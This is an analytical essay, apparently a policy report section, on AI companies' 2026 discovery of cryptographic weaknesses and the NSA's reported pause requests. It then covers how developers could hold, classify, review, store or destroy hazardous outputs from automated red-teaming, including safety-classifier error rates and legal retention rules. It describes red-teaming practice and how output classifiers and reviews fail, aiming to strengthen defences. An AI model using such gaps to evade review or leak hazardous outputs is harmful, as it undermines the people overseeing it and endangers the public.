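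These controls failed because strong encryption was useful to millions of people, and foreign programmers could write it as well as Americans could. They also did lasting harm, because programmers left the weakened encryption in place, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using it.

But the comparison with the present is imperfect. In the 1990s the government was trying to limit the protection that encryption provided, and most of the public wanted more of it. A method for breaking encryption protects nobody directly, and few people need its details to install replacement encryption. The method might therefore be easier to keep secret, for a while, than encryption software was.

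### What the companies and the NSA confirmed in 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Ingham's *Altman says US government will set rules for AI cryptography work* (2026) reported that the agency stressed there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

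According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), several days of conflicting warnings unsettled the markets before Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated their public statements with the administration. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Both companies told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

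Both companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and neither named an algorithm. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Securing the models may matter as much as restricting the findings, because someone who stole a model could perhaps find the weaknesses again. The companies are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that these will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

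Outsiders can't check how promptly the companies reported, because the companies withheld the dates. The companies' account does suggest that they restricted the material soon after finding it, though nobody has pointed to a law that required them to.

Repairing a weakness reveals something about it, even if nobody describes it publicly. On December 3 Google said that from mid-March it would stop recognizing website certificates based on one widely used form of cryptography, citing "increased urgency", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI’s Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*. The weaknesses may or may not lie in that form of cryptography, but foreign code-breakers can read the announcement too, just as Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American physicists had stopped publishing.

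### What unnamed sources say

Accounts of what the government asked for rest mostly on anonymous sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that private talks had been under way since the summer. By this account, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not tell whether every company had complied.

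Reuters went further on December 6, in a story The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Its two sources said that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The story also reported that Google had nearly halted its work in November. Only one of the sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

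The same sources described three rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. The agency would be the first to see any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking. Companies would have to limit how far commercial users could go in looking for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, which Anthropic and OpenAI say they are already beginning to do. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

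Later retellings have made the proposals sound more settled. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) said that the NSA had "directed" the companies to limit their research, that academics would lose access to AI tools for encryption work, and that the agency's legal authority was unclear. Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) more carefully attributed the pauses and proposals to Reuters' sources and noted that The Next Web had not verified them.

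The agency said on December 8 that it was working with AI companies to protect them from foreign spies and was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). But it did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow cryptography research, as DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. The agency's statement does not contradict the central claim, because it could have made such a request and still believed that it was not slowing technology down.

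Two public remarks make the reported talks easier to believe, though neither confirms a pause. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all AI models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast released on December 6 that he expected the government to "set the plan and the rules of engagement" for cryptography.

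### Should the government decide?

Altman called cryptography a "huge national security issue" and said the government had "correctly" decided to control the order of events, the checking of algorithms and "who sees what, when". An AI company does not know which military or diplomatic systems depend on a weak algorithm, and it has no mandate to decide when the rest of the world should find out. It may also be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing from it. VandeHei argues that only the NSA has the technical skill to test the top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis, and he calls its intervention "smart, proactive thinking".

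The agency's behavior in December supports this case. If it had wanted to exploit the weaknesses quietly, it would have had little reason to tell the world to change its encryption. According to VandeHei, it issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected.

On the other side, Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in *Fortune* on December 4 that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. She favored careful disclosure rather than posting attacks online. The companies cited her article approvingly in their joint statement, although both had already paused, according to press accounts. Altman's position is compatible with hers, since he could think the government has the right to decide and still hope it decides against a long pause. He also expects "lots of models around the world" to find serious flaws in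 current cryptography, which supports her argument.

Castro, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that limits on finding weaknesses would leave Americans more exposed. He also doubts that the NSA is a neutral judge. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the agency had secretly tried to undermine cryptographic protections, in part by influencing a US standard for generating keys. Standards officials later withdrew the algorithm. This history is a good reason to worry about giving the NSA a first look at weaknesses, because it could use one to read other people's messages while it considered whether to disclose it. It is a weaker argument against withholding an attack method for a few months, since a finder with no interest in spying might do the same.

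The post-quantum standards are a stronger reason not to stop the research. Cryptographers trust an algorithm because capable people have tried for years to break it and failed. Governments are now urging everyone to adopt the new standards, several of which rely on mathematical structures called lattices. Castro notes that Anthropic's published work on lattices has raised questions about the safety margins of some schemes. If American developers stop testing, the world could end up protecting its secrets with algorithms that the best available attackers have not been allowed to examine. A pause that exempted research on the new standards would avoid most of this harm, but the press accounts describe no such exemption.

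The proposed clearances would also exclude some of the people best able to do the work. Andrew Curran pointed out on X that some employees of the three companies, including very prominent ones, are not US citizens and might find a clearance difficult or impossible to get (quoted in Cowen, 2026, *The show so far*). Reuters noted that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that many industry figures and independent experts also think research controls would damage national security.

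### How long the secret can last

The joint statement doesn't say whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they did, one company's secrecy could not have kept the finding from the other for more than a few months. If they found different ones, secrecy is only slightly more promising, since two teams with comparable models reached the same kind of result at about the same time. Either way, the old RAND rate of about 6 percent a year looks like a poor guide. Other developers will presumably catch up, and some will be in countries where the NSA can't ask for a pause.

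Early secrecy can still be useful even if others later rediscover the weakness. A few months of secrecy can give people time to make repairs, while publishing the method would immediately let far less capable attackers use it. But secrecy protects the public only while repairs are progressing faster than rivals' efforts to find the weakness.

Ninety days would be much too short here. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their move to post-quantum cryptography to take several more years, but have brought it forward to the first half of 2027. Organizations with older equipment and fewer engineers will need longer. They also have to plan without knowing which systems are weakest. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity researcher, told Democracy Now! that the government should provide much clearer information.

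The 2026 arrangement resembles coordinated disclosure in most ways, since the finders restricted the material early, told the authorities and gave defenders a remedy before the details. But coordinated disclosure sets a deadline, and the joint statement gives no date for releasing the methods or for reviewing the decision to withhold them. The companies also consult an agency about timing whose job includes breaking codes. An annual review, which the government already requires for flaws it keeps for itself, would be easy to add. A shorter interval would suit the speed of AI research better, and the reviewers should include somebody whose only job is defense.

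## Holding every output until review: benefits, costs and error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI could tell that their cryptographic findings were serious, but a developer with 100,000 files from automated red-teaming usually can't tell which of them matter, if any do. The strongest argument for provisionally holding all of them is that a developer can lift a mistaken hold on a harmless file after losing some time, but can't collect the copies of a dangerous file it has released by mistake.

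Judge Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb article depended on the risk of a catastrophe, whereas this argument assumes only that the developer will soon know more than it does now. Nobody has read a brand-new output, but an hour later a classifier may have scored it, and within weeks an expert may have examined it. A developer that waits can act on the results.

Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, connect this to Collingridge's dilemma, an idea from a 1980 book on controlling technology. People can control a technology early on, when they know little about its effects, but they lose much of that control by the time they know enough. Holding outputs until review lets people keep control while they learn about the effects.

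Holds are not fully reversible, however, because lifting one does not recover the lost time. If the California botulinum toxin had been as dangerous as its discoverers believed, patients might have died while the CDC waited for a sample. Trump and colleagues add that a pause matters only if people use it to fix problems, because otherwise it only delays the same harm.

### When a hold is worth its cost

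A developer can weigh the two mistakes with a simple condition. Holding one output is worthwhile if

p(1 − q)L > c

where p is the chance that release leads to harm, q is the chance that the harm would happen anyway, L is the size of the loss, and c is the cost of the delay. The left side is the expected loss that the hold prevents.

Suppose p is 0.001, q is 0.9 and L is $100 million. The expected loss from release is then $100,000, but nine-tenths of that would occur anyway. The hold prevents the remaining $10,000, so it is worth a delay that costs up to that amount. These figures are illustrative, and small changes in them can greatly affect the result. Raising q to 0.99, for example, reduces the value of the hold to $1,000.

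Some evidence on p exists for software flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws from the first half of 2026 that researchers had found with AI, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent (Joos, 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*). That is 13 times the figure in the example, but it isn't quite the same quantity, because makers usually repair a flaw before it becomes public, which lowers the rate, and the count leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Weapon plans have no comparable record, so any estimate of p for them is largely a guess.

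Developers rarely measure q either. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports seldom compare a model's help with what a motivated person could do using ordinary tools such as web search. The weapons-planning study by Gupta and colleagues is an exception because it had a search-only group.

Without such a comparison, a developer has to rely on indirect evidence. *Beyond sequence similarity*, an article on screening orders for synthetic DNA, argues that new variants of well-known protein toxins add very little information hazard because the underlying biology is already public. In other words, q is close to 1. For software, developers can look at how often different people report the same flaw. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program he helps develop,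 draw more than one report. Because this estimate covers only people who reported what they found, it indicates how readily flaws are rediscovered but doesn't measure how often they lead to harm.

The cost of delay, c, grows over time, and q rises as other developers' models catch up, so a developer has to recheck the condition.

### Sorting by machine, then by expert

Developers can reduce delays by reviewing outputs in two stages. A classifier scores every output, and experts read only those it flags. The best-documented example is the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA. Anthropic reports that, in a test on artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct.

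The false-positive rate of zero is less impressive than it sounds. Anthropic used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The three percentages are consistent only if about a quarter of the prompts, or roughly 80, were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless text would still make no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts about one time in five.

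In live use, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic corrected this by adding a step that summarizes several flagged conversations together, which supplied the missing context. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

Suppose an automated run produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1 percent are dangerous. Assume that a classifier catches 94.8 percent of the dangerous ones, as in Anthropic's test, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others.

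| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 948 | 1,980 | 2,928 |
| Not flagged | 52 | 97,020 | 97,072 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

An expert who spends 15 minutes on each output needs 732 hours, or about 18 working weeks, to read the flagged ones. Reading every output would take 25,000 hours, more than 12 years of full-time work. About two-thirds of the flagged outputs are harmless, and that share grows quickly when dangerous outputs are rarer. If one output in a thousand were dangerous, only one flagged output in 22 would be.

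To make this saving, the developer releases 52 dangerous outputs. On the earlier figures, each represents $10,000 in preventable loss, or $520,000 altogether. Finding them would mean reading another 97,072 outputs, which would take about 24,000 hours, so each hour of reading would prevent about $21 of expected loss, less than a weapons expert's hourly pay. If L were $1 trillion, roughly the scale of a pandemic, and the other figures stayed the same, each hour would prevent more than $200,000, and the developer should read every output. In reality, p would probably be far lower for a pandemic, though nobody knows by how much. The calculation supports trusting a classifier with moderate harms but is much less reassuring about the worst ones.

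A red-team log is also harder to sort than ordinary traffic. In a run that repeatedly asks for weapon designs, nearly every output is about weapons, including the refusals and the nonsense, so a classifier that sorts by topic would flag most of the log. The developer would need a classifier that recognizes uplift, meaning real help toward building a weapon. That is harder to detect, because an answer that looks expert may provide very little of it.

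Anthropic's search for software flaws is an example of two-stage review at scale. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not generally available, to find and repair flaws. It also used the model to search open-source software. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as high or critical in severity. Anthropic reports that 90.6 percent were real, but that reviewers confirmed the severity of only 62.4 percent. The model was therefore better at recognizing flaws than at judging their danger, which is the skill needed to decide what to hold. The reviewers checked only flaws the model had found, so these figures don't measure how many it missed.

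Human review then became the bottleneck. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws from a year of searching. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six. VulnCheck calculated that five months into Glasswing, 9.8 percent of the findings had reached the software's maintainers. It also quoted Anthropic's description of human review as "the rate limiting step".

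A thriller premise can wait for review without hurting anyone, but a software flaw stays open while it waits because the only people who can repair it don't know about it. Anthropic has sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, with a warning that some may be false. Requiring review before any sharing can therefore increase the danger from software flaws, and coordinated disclosure works better for them.

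### Where sorting breaks down

A classifier that scores outputs individually can't detect a dangerous compilation of harmless ones. Reviewers can't check every combination either, because the 97,072 unflagged outputs in the example form about 4.7 billion pairs, and a useful plan may draw on a dozen files. Trump and colleagues expect that the riskiest future systems may link ordinary-looking steps, such as searching, designing and troubleshooting, and they want reviewers to examine the whole chain. Anthropic does some of this by summarizing conversations together, but it starts from conversations that the classifier has already flagged. Reviewers could group outputs by the goal the software was pursuing and check a summary of each group. This would catch a plan spread across a single run, but not one spread across several.

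Other outputs are plausible but possibly wrong. For bug reports like this, Linux developers require a reproducer, a way to trigger the bug and confirm that it happens. If nobody can reproduce a bug, they don't count it as a security bug. A reviewer can't apply that rule to a new toxin, because the confirming experiment would mean making the toxin. Even work on paper has risks, since *Beyond sequence similarity* warns that studying hazardous biological functions outside secure institutions could endanger the public. The reviewer therefore has to guess, and if they say they don't know, the file is held indefinitely.

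There are also too few qualified reviewers. Nuclear security experts told the Frontier Model Forum that the risks are difficult to assess without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) suggests avoiding the problem by concentrating on protecting nuclear sites and materials. This is sensible for the Forum but doesn't help a company with a suspicious design on its server. If the run in the example took place every night, the developer would need more than 90 full-time reviewers, and the NNSA is unlikely to provide any company with that many cleared weapons scientists.

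### If the model can write it again

Critics of a hold can object that the model can regenerate whatever the developer locks away. On this view, the model is the hazard, and securing its old outputs achieves little while the model remains accessible.

The Linux developers have adopted this reasoning as policy. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, the project's guide to reporting flaws, tells anyone who found a bug with AI assistance that "you must treat it as public". The project's security team had found that several researchers keep discovering the same AI-detected bugs at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. The private security list used to receive two or three reports a week. By March 2026 it received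 five to ten a day, including many duplicates that the people reporting them couldn't recognize as such.

This is the opposite of treating an output as hazardous from creation, and it seems right for bugs that anybody can find with a public tool, where q in the hold condition is close to 1. Even so, the Linux guide tells people not to publish the reproducer, which an attacker could use immediately, and to give it privately to maintainers who ask. The developers release only the description.

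The objection is weaker when few people have access to the model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release, so outsiders couldn't ask it for the same results. Anthropic's decision is consistent with the critics' main point, that a dangerous model needs restricting. But restricting the model doesn't make its outputs safe to publish, because someone who steals a finished attack can use it without the model.

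Regeneration is also easiest where software can check the answer. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a developer who knew only roughly what an unpublished flaw was about, but whose AI agents found a way to exploit it before a fix was available. An agent can try thousands of attacks on a program and keep the one that works. Someone who asks a model for a thousand weapon designs can't test them this way, so a file in which an expert has marked the workable design contains information that access to the model doesn't provide. The hold is most useful for files like this and least useful for ordinary software bugs.

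### Hidden failures and slow defenders

Red-team outputs show where a developer's model fails, so the developer has reasons unrelated to safety for keeping them secret. Trump and colleagues warn that a pause before release can become a "moat" against competitors or a "liability shield". When Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* complained that the public had seen "a highlight reel" of successes and could not tell how often the model flagged sound code as flawed. Anthropic has since published figures on confirmed and rejected findings, so the criticism applies less now.

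Too much secrecy also slows repairs. The Linux guide says that most reports to the security team concern ordinary bugs wrongly labeled as security problems. It adds that small closed groups are less likely to find the best repair, because they may overlook how people use the software and have fewer ways to test a fix. Temporary holds can also overrun. According to The Next Web, Garrity found that more than 150 of Anthropic's findings had passed the deadline in the company's disclosure policy without any update.

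A developer can answer part of this by publishing facts about its outputs while holding the outputs. Anthropic's dashboard includes hash commitments, which are short codes computed from each finding. The code reveals practically nothing about the text, but when the company publishes the finding, anyone can check that it matches, so the company can't quietly rewrite it. A hash commitment doesn't show that the finding deserved to be secret, and it can't expose failures that the developer never listed.

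Deadlines are a stronger remedy. The Linux developers will delay the release of a repair for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only to allow for testing and large-scale installation. Bagnall gives a good reason to keep a short delay: AI makes it easier to work out an attack from a repair, so it matters more that everyone installs the repair at the same time. For slower problems in biology, Trump and colleagues recommend that whoever places a hold write down what triggered it, what evidence would end it and who decides.

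### Labels and small circles

Labelling files "dangerous" also helps a thief find the ones worth stealing. Instead of searching 100,000 files, most of them worthless, an intruder may find the best 948 sorted into one folder with an expert's notes. Holding every output avoids this problem at first, whereas marking only the hazardous ones does not, because a thief can't use a status that every file shares to pick out the dangerous files. But this advantage disappears as soon as review begins, since a thief could often use the grader's ranking even without a label.

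Developers can make theft less rewarding by planting decoys. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe fake biological records that look realistic but contain a subtle impossibility, such as a protein that could not fold. Opening one triggers an alarm. They caution that decoys must not enter legitimate research. Language models write plausible but wrong plans even when not asked to, so a red team would have plenty of material for decoys.

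The last objection is that a hold concentrates knowledge in a few companies and agencies. Trump and colleagues note that Glasswing began with about 50 partners, many of which had large security teams and close ties to Anthropic, before it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. The relevant expertise in biology is more scattered, across hospitals, universities, public health laboratories and companies that make DNA to order, so a small group would miss much of it. This is a serious drawback of long holds, but a delay of a few days deprives outside experts of very little.

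### Grading by danger

A developer that holds every output on the same terms treats a thriller premise like a pathogen design. Several recent proposals instead grade material by danger. The most detailed, the Biosecurity Data Levels proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues, sorts data about viruses by what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach an AI model | Proposed access |
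|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity, hardware keys and hidden watermarks |
| 3 | What makes viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, within a secure computing environment |
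| 4 | What makes variants from likely pandemic families worse than known natural strains | Pre-screening, with further checks in the same environment |

Nearly all biological data would stay at level 0. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an introduction to an interview with senior scientist Jassi Pannu, puts the restricted share at about 1 percent. At levels 3 and 4, researchers would send their code to the data and take away only results that someone had checked.

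The evidence that training data matters comes from models such as Evo 2, which learned from DNA sequences. Its developers left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. It improved after some of the Bloomfield team trained it further on viruses that infect humans. Leaving data out can therefore weaken a dangerous ability, but only while nobody else can obtain the data and train the model on it.

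A scientist would choose the level before collecting any data, ideally with a simple official tool. A committee would then check the choice by a guaranteed deadline, and a new independent Pathogen Data Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would apply to both private and government-funded laboratories, but only to new data, because nobody can retrieve what is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues want definitions objective enough that a committee doesn't have to debate what somebody might "reasonably" anticipate, although their draft levels still rely on that wording.

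Support for the scheme is narrower than some coverage suggests. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues, they endorsed data controls in general, and the levels are one attempt to design them. In a companion article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), the proposal's supporters ask governments to reassess the restrictions regularly. This is reasonable because some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from its genetic sequence alone, and if that becomes common, the distinction between level 1 and the higher levels will matter little.

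The scheme would also have been hard to apply in January 2020. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that much of the early research on the coronavirus might have fallen into levels 3 and 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but a panel would have had to recognize the outbreak before anyone knew its scale. Vaccine designers were using the data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An automatic exception that officials could later withdraw would avoid the delay but could open dangerous data too soon.

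One proposal closer to red-teaming is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which divides what developers learn from biological tests into three tiers. Developers would publish research questions, general methods and main findings, share full threat models only with trusted networks, and keep specific weaknesses of a model among the few parties who need to know. By default, information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe, but a weakness can move once the developer repairs it or after a set period, such as 12 months. The brief has no separate entry for raw outputs, though the Forum said in its *Progress Update* that its members were drafting guidance on them.

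*BioTIER* (2026) grades a model's answers. Models would refuse to answer general users on the narrowest and most dangerous set of topics, answer verified researchers on a middle set, and answer freely on everything else.

The Biosecurity Data Levels don't transfer directly to red-team outputs, because they classify data by what a model could learn from it, whereas an attack plan is dangerous because of what a person could learn from it. A chatbot's written plan for releasing a virus would probably count as level 0, because it contains no laboratory data. The levels do cover some computer-generated material, such as protein structures that a model predicts from viral sequences.

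The timing transfers better, because a developer could grade a red-teaming run by its goal before it starts, as a scientist grades an experiment. One decision would then set the conditions for 100,000 outputs. A run that asks for ways to make a virus more contagious could start under the strictest hold, with experts already booked, while a test of whether a model obeys a word limit could start without a hold. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* argues similarly for narrow triggers in reviewing biological AI models, since most pose no substantial risk and review shouldn't delay them. A run with a harmless goal can still produce an unexpected hazardous output, so the classifier would have to score its outputs too, but the developer could reserve its experts' time for runs where a missed output would do the most damage.

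## Keeping or destroying the outputs

After a reviewer decides that an output is dangerous, the developer must decide whether to keep it. Developers have good reasons to keep such files and are sometimes legally required to, although destroying them would remove the risk of theft. The main exception is sexual images of children, which are generally illegal to possess from the moment a model makes them.

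### What the files are still good for

Developers keep dangerous outputs mainly to repair the model and to test the next one, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red's attacks. They also need examples to train safeguards such as classifiers, and they need the original text if they want to apply a better grader a year later.

These uses require different parts of the record. To check whether a repaired model still gives a dangerous answer, testers need the prompt and the scoring standard but not the old answer. To train a classifier, they may need answers, though artificial examples can sometimes replace real ones. A developer could therefore delete many of the answers early, but it would have to guard the prompts as closely as the answers, since someone could use the prompts to generate the answers again.

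The files also show what the developer knew and when, which can hurt it in court. But if an attack followed a model's plan, investigators would want to know whether the model had written the same plan in testing and whether anyone had fixed the problem. A developer that has destroyed its transcripts can't prove that its published failure rates are right.

### How a stored file escapes

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, according to a 2024 *New York Times* report. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Red-team outputs can end up in a messaging system when an engineer pastes in a passage to ask a colleague about it.

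Some defenses that protect a model's weights don't work for text. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which helps because the weights are enormous files. An attack plan may be three pages long, so an insider could email it, photograph it or remember the important part.

The risk of a leak also grows the longer a file is kept. A file with a hypothetical 2 percent chance of leaking each year would have about an 18 percent chance of leaking within ten years.

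Deleting a file often leaves copies in backups. A developer can make those copies unreadable by encrypting each red-teaming run with its own key and later destroying every copy of the key. Any copies that somebody has already decrypted will remain readable.

Outputs can also leak into the training data of later models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 had picked up details from the fictional scenarios of an earlier safety experiment, because transcripts that researchers had published ended up in its training data. Developers try to prevent this with canary strings, unique codes that mark a file for training software to skip, but someone who copies a passage out of the file usually leaves the code behind.

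### What developers disclose about storage

A careful developer would keep dangerous outputs on a system separate from its ordinary files and its training data, encrypt them, and hold the keys somewhere else. It would log everyone who opened or copied a file. Each collection would have a named custodian, because when a folder belongs to a whole department, everyone can easily forget what is in it. On a set expiry date, the custodian would have to justify keeping the collection or destroy it.

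Developers have published little about whether they keep or destroy red-team outputs. Even for the cryptographic findings of 2026, public accounts don't reveal who can open the files or when the companies will destroy them.

Developers have disclosed more about how they store users' chats than about how they store red-team outputs. In 2025 Anthropic told users that it normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but that if its safety software had flagged a chat, it could keep the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Flagged chats are kept longer because they are useful for improving safeguards. In the same year OpenAI described how it stored chats that a court had ordered it to keep. It put them in a separate secure system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open. Nothing obvious would prevent developers from publishing a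 similar description for red-team outputs.

Official rules also concentrate on weights. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), commits signatories to protecting their models and physical infrastructure until they securely delete the weights or release them to the public. It contains no comparable commitment for transcripts. It forbids signatories to train their models on the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission, but this doesn't cover the developer's own tests, which are probably the larger source of transcripts.

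California's law on advanced AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. They must also report critical safety incidents, but the definition covers stolen weights only if somebody dies or is injured, and it doesn't mention stolen outputs. If a thief copied a developer's archive of weapon plans, the developer might have nothing to report under this law until the plans caused harm.

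A voluntary UK code on AI security requires secure processes for disposing of data at the end of its life, according to AGORA's summary, *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025).

### What developers must keep

The EU code sets the longest retention period. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their model evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

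The ten-year rule covers descriptions of evaluations, not their raw outputs, so it doesn't require anyone to store weapon plans for a decade. But for each relevant evaluation, signatories must also send the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, along with any transcript that materially affects how people understand the risk. The office can later ask for a larger random sample, and the code sets no deadline for such requests, so a developer that had destroyed everything couldn't comply.

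This provision can also send dangerous text to the regulator. Five random samples have about a 5 percent chance of including at least one dangerous output if 1 percent of the run's outputs are dangerous, and a 67 percent chance if 20 percent are. Signatories can redact only what national security laws require, but they can send the samples through a secure channel. A developer could limit what it stores by drawing a large random sample soon after the run, sealing it for the regulator, and destroying any other outputs it no longer needs.

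SB 53 has a narrower retention rule, which covers only what a developer removes from the safety documents it publishes to comply with the law. Developers can redact these documents for several reasons, including public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. If a transcript never appears in such a document, the developer can delete it immediately.

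New York originally planned to require much more. An early version of its RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's website, would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the tests, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The law firm A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a similar testing record in the law the governor signed in December 2025. But an amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced that text with a five-year rule almost identical to California's. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

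The amendment gives developers more freedom to destroy hazardous files, but makes it harder to check a safety claim years later. Even the stricter version required only enough detail to repeat the procedure, so a developer could perhaps have complied without keeping the dangerous answers, though it would probably have had to keep the prompts.

Public records requests can expose files that a government holds, and Stephen Arnon feared this would happen to the botulinum sequence. Under SB 53, California's public records act does not cover incident reports or assessments of risk from a developer's internal use of its models. The New York law has a similar exemption.

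### When a court forbids deletion

A lawsuit can override all these schedules. In the United States, anyone who reasonably expects to be sued has to preserve relevant records, and lawyers call the instruction to do so a litigation hold. If a company loses electronic records because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, a federal judge can order it to make up for the damage to the other side's case. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell jurors to assume that the records were unfavorable, or decide the case against the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that hasn't started, is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

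In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and thought the logs might contain evidence. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new material ended that September. A legal hold this broad also preserves any weapon plans in the logs.

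A rule that required developers to destroy hazardous outputs would therefore need an exception for litigation and subpoenas. The exception could still include strict storage rules, because a developer can preserve a file without keeping it easy to access. A developer could ask the judge for permission to move the dangerous files offline and leave the key with a neutral custodian. Asking before moving anything would be wise, since an opponent might mistake the move for concealment.

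### Images that are illegal from creation

US law allows people to possess most weapon plans, but it is much stricter about realistic sexual images of children. Federal law counts a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from one of a real minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct, and no official has to classify it first. This rule is the closest existing parallel to treating an output as hazardous from creation.

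The constitutional position isn't fully settled. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge that a man had possessed, in his home, obscene AI-generated images of children. The charge relied on a separate obscenity law, and the government appealed.

People who possess illegal images have a narrow defense if they had fewer than three and let nobody except law enforcement see them. They must also have acted promptly and in good faith, either by taking reasonable steps to destroy each image or by reporting the matter to law enforcement and giving officers access.

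This defense hardly helps a red team. Automated software can make hundreds of images before anyone looks at the first, and a tester who asks a colleague for a second opinion has shown the image to someone else. The defense also applies only to possession charges, so it wouldn't protect a tester charged with producing the images. Reporting doesn't always lead to quick destruction either, because an online service that reports such material to the national clearinghouse must preserve the contents of the report for a year.

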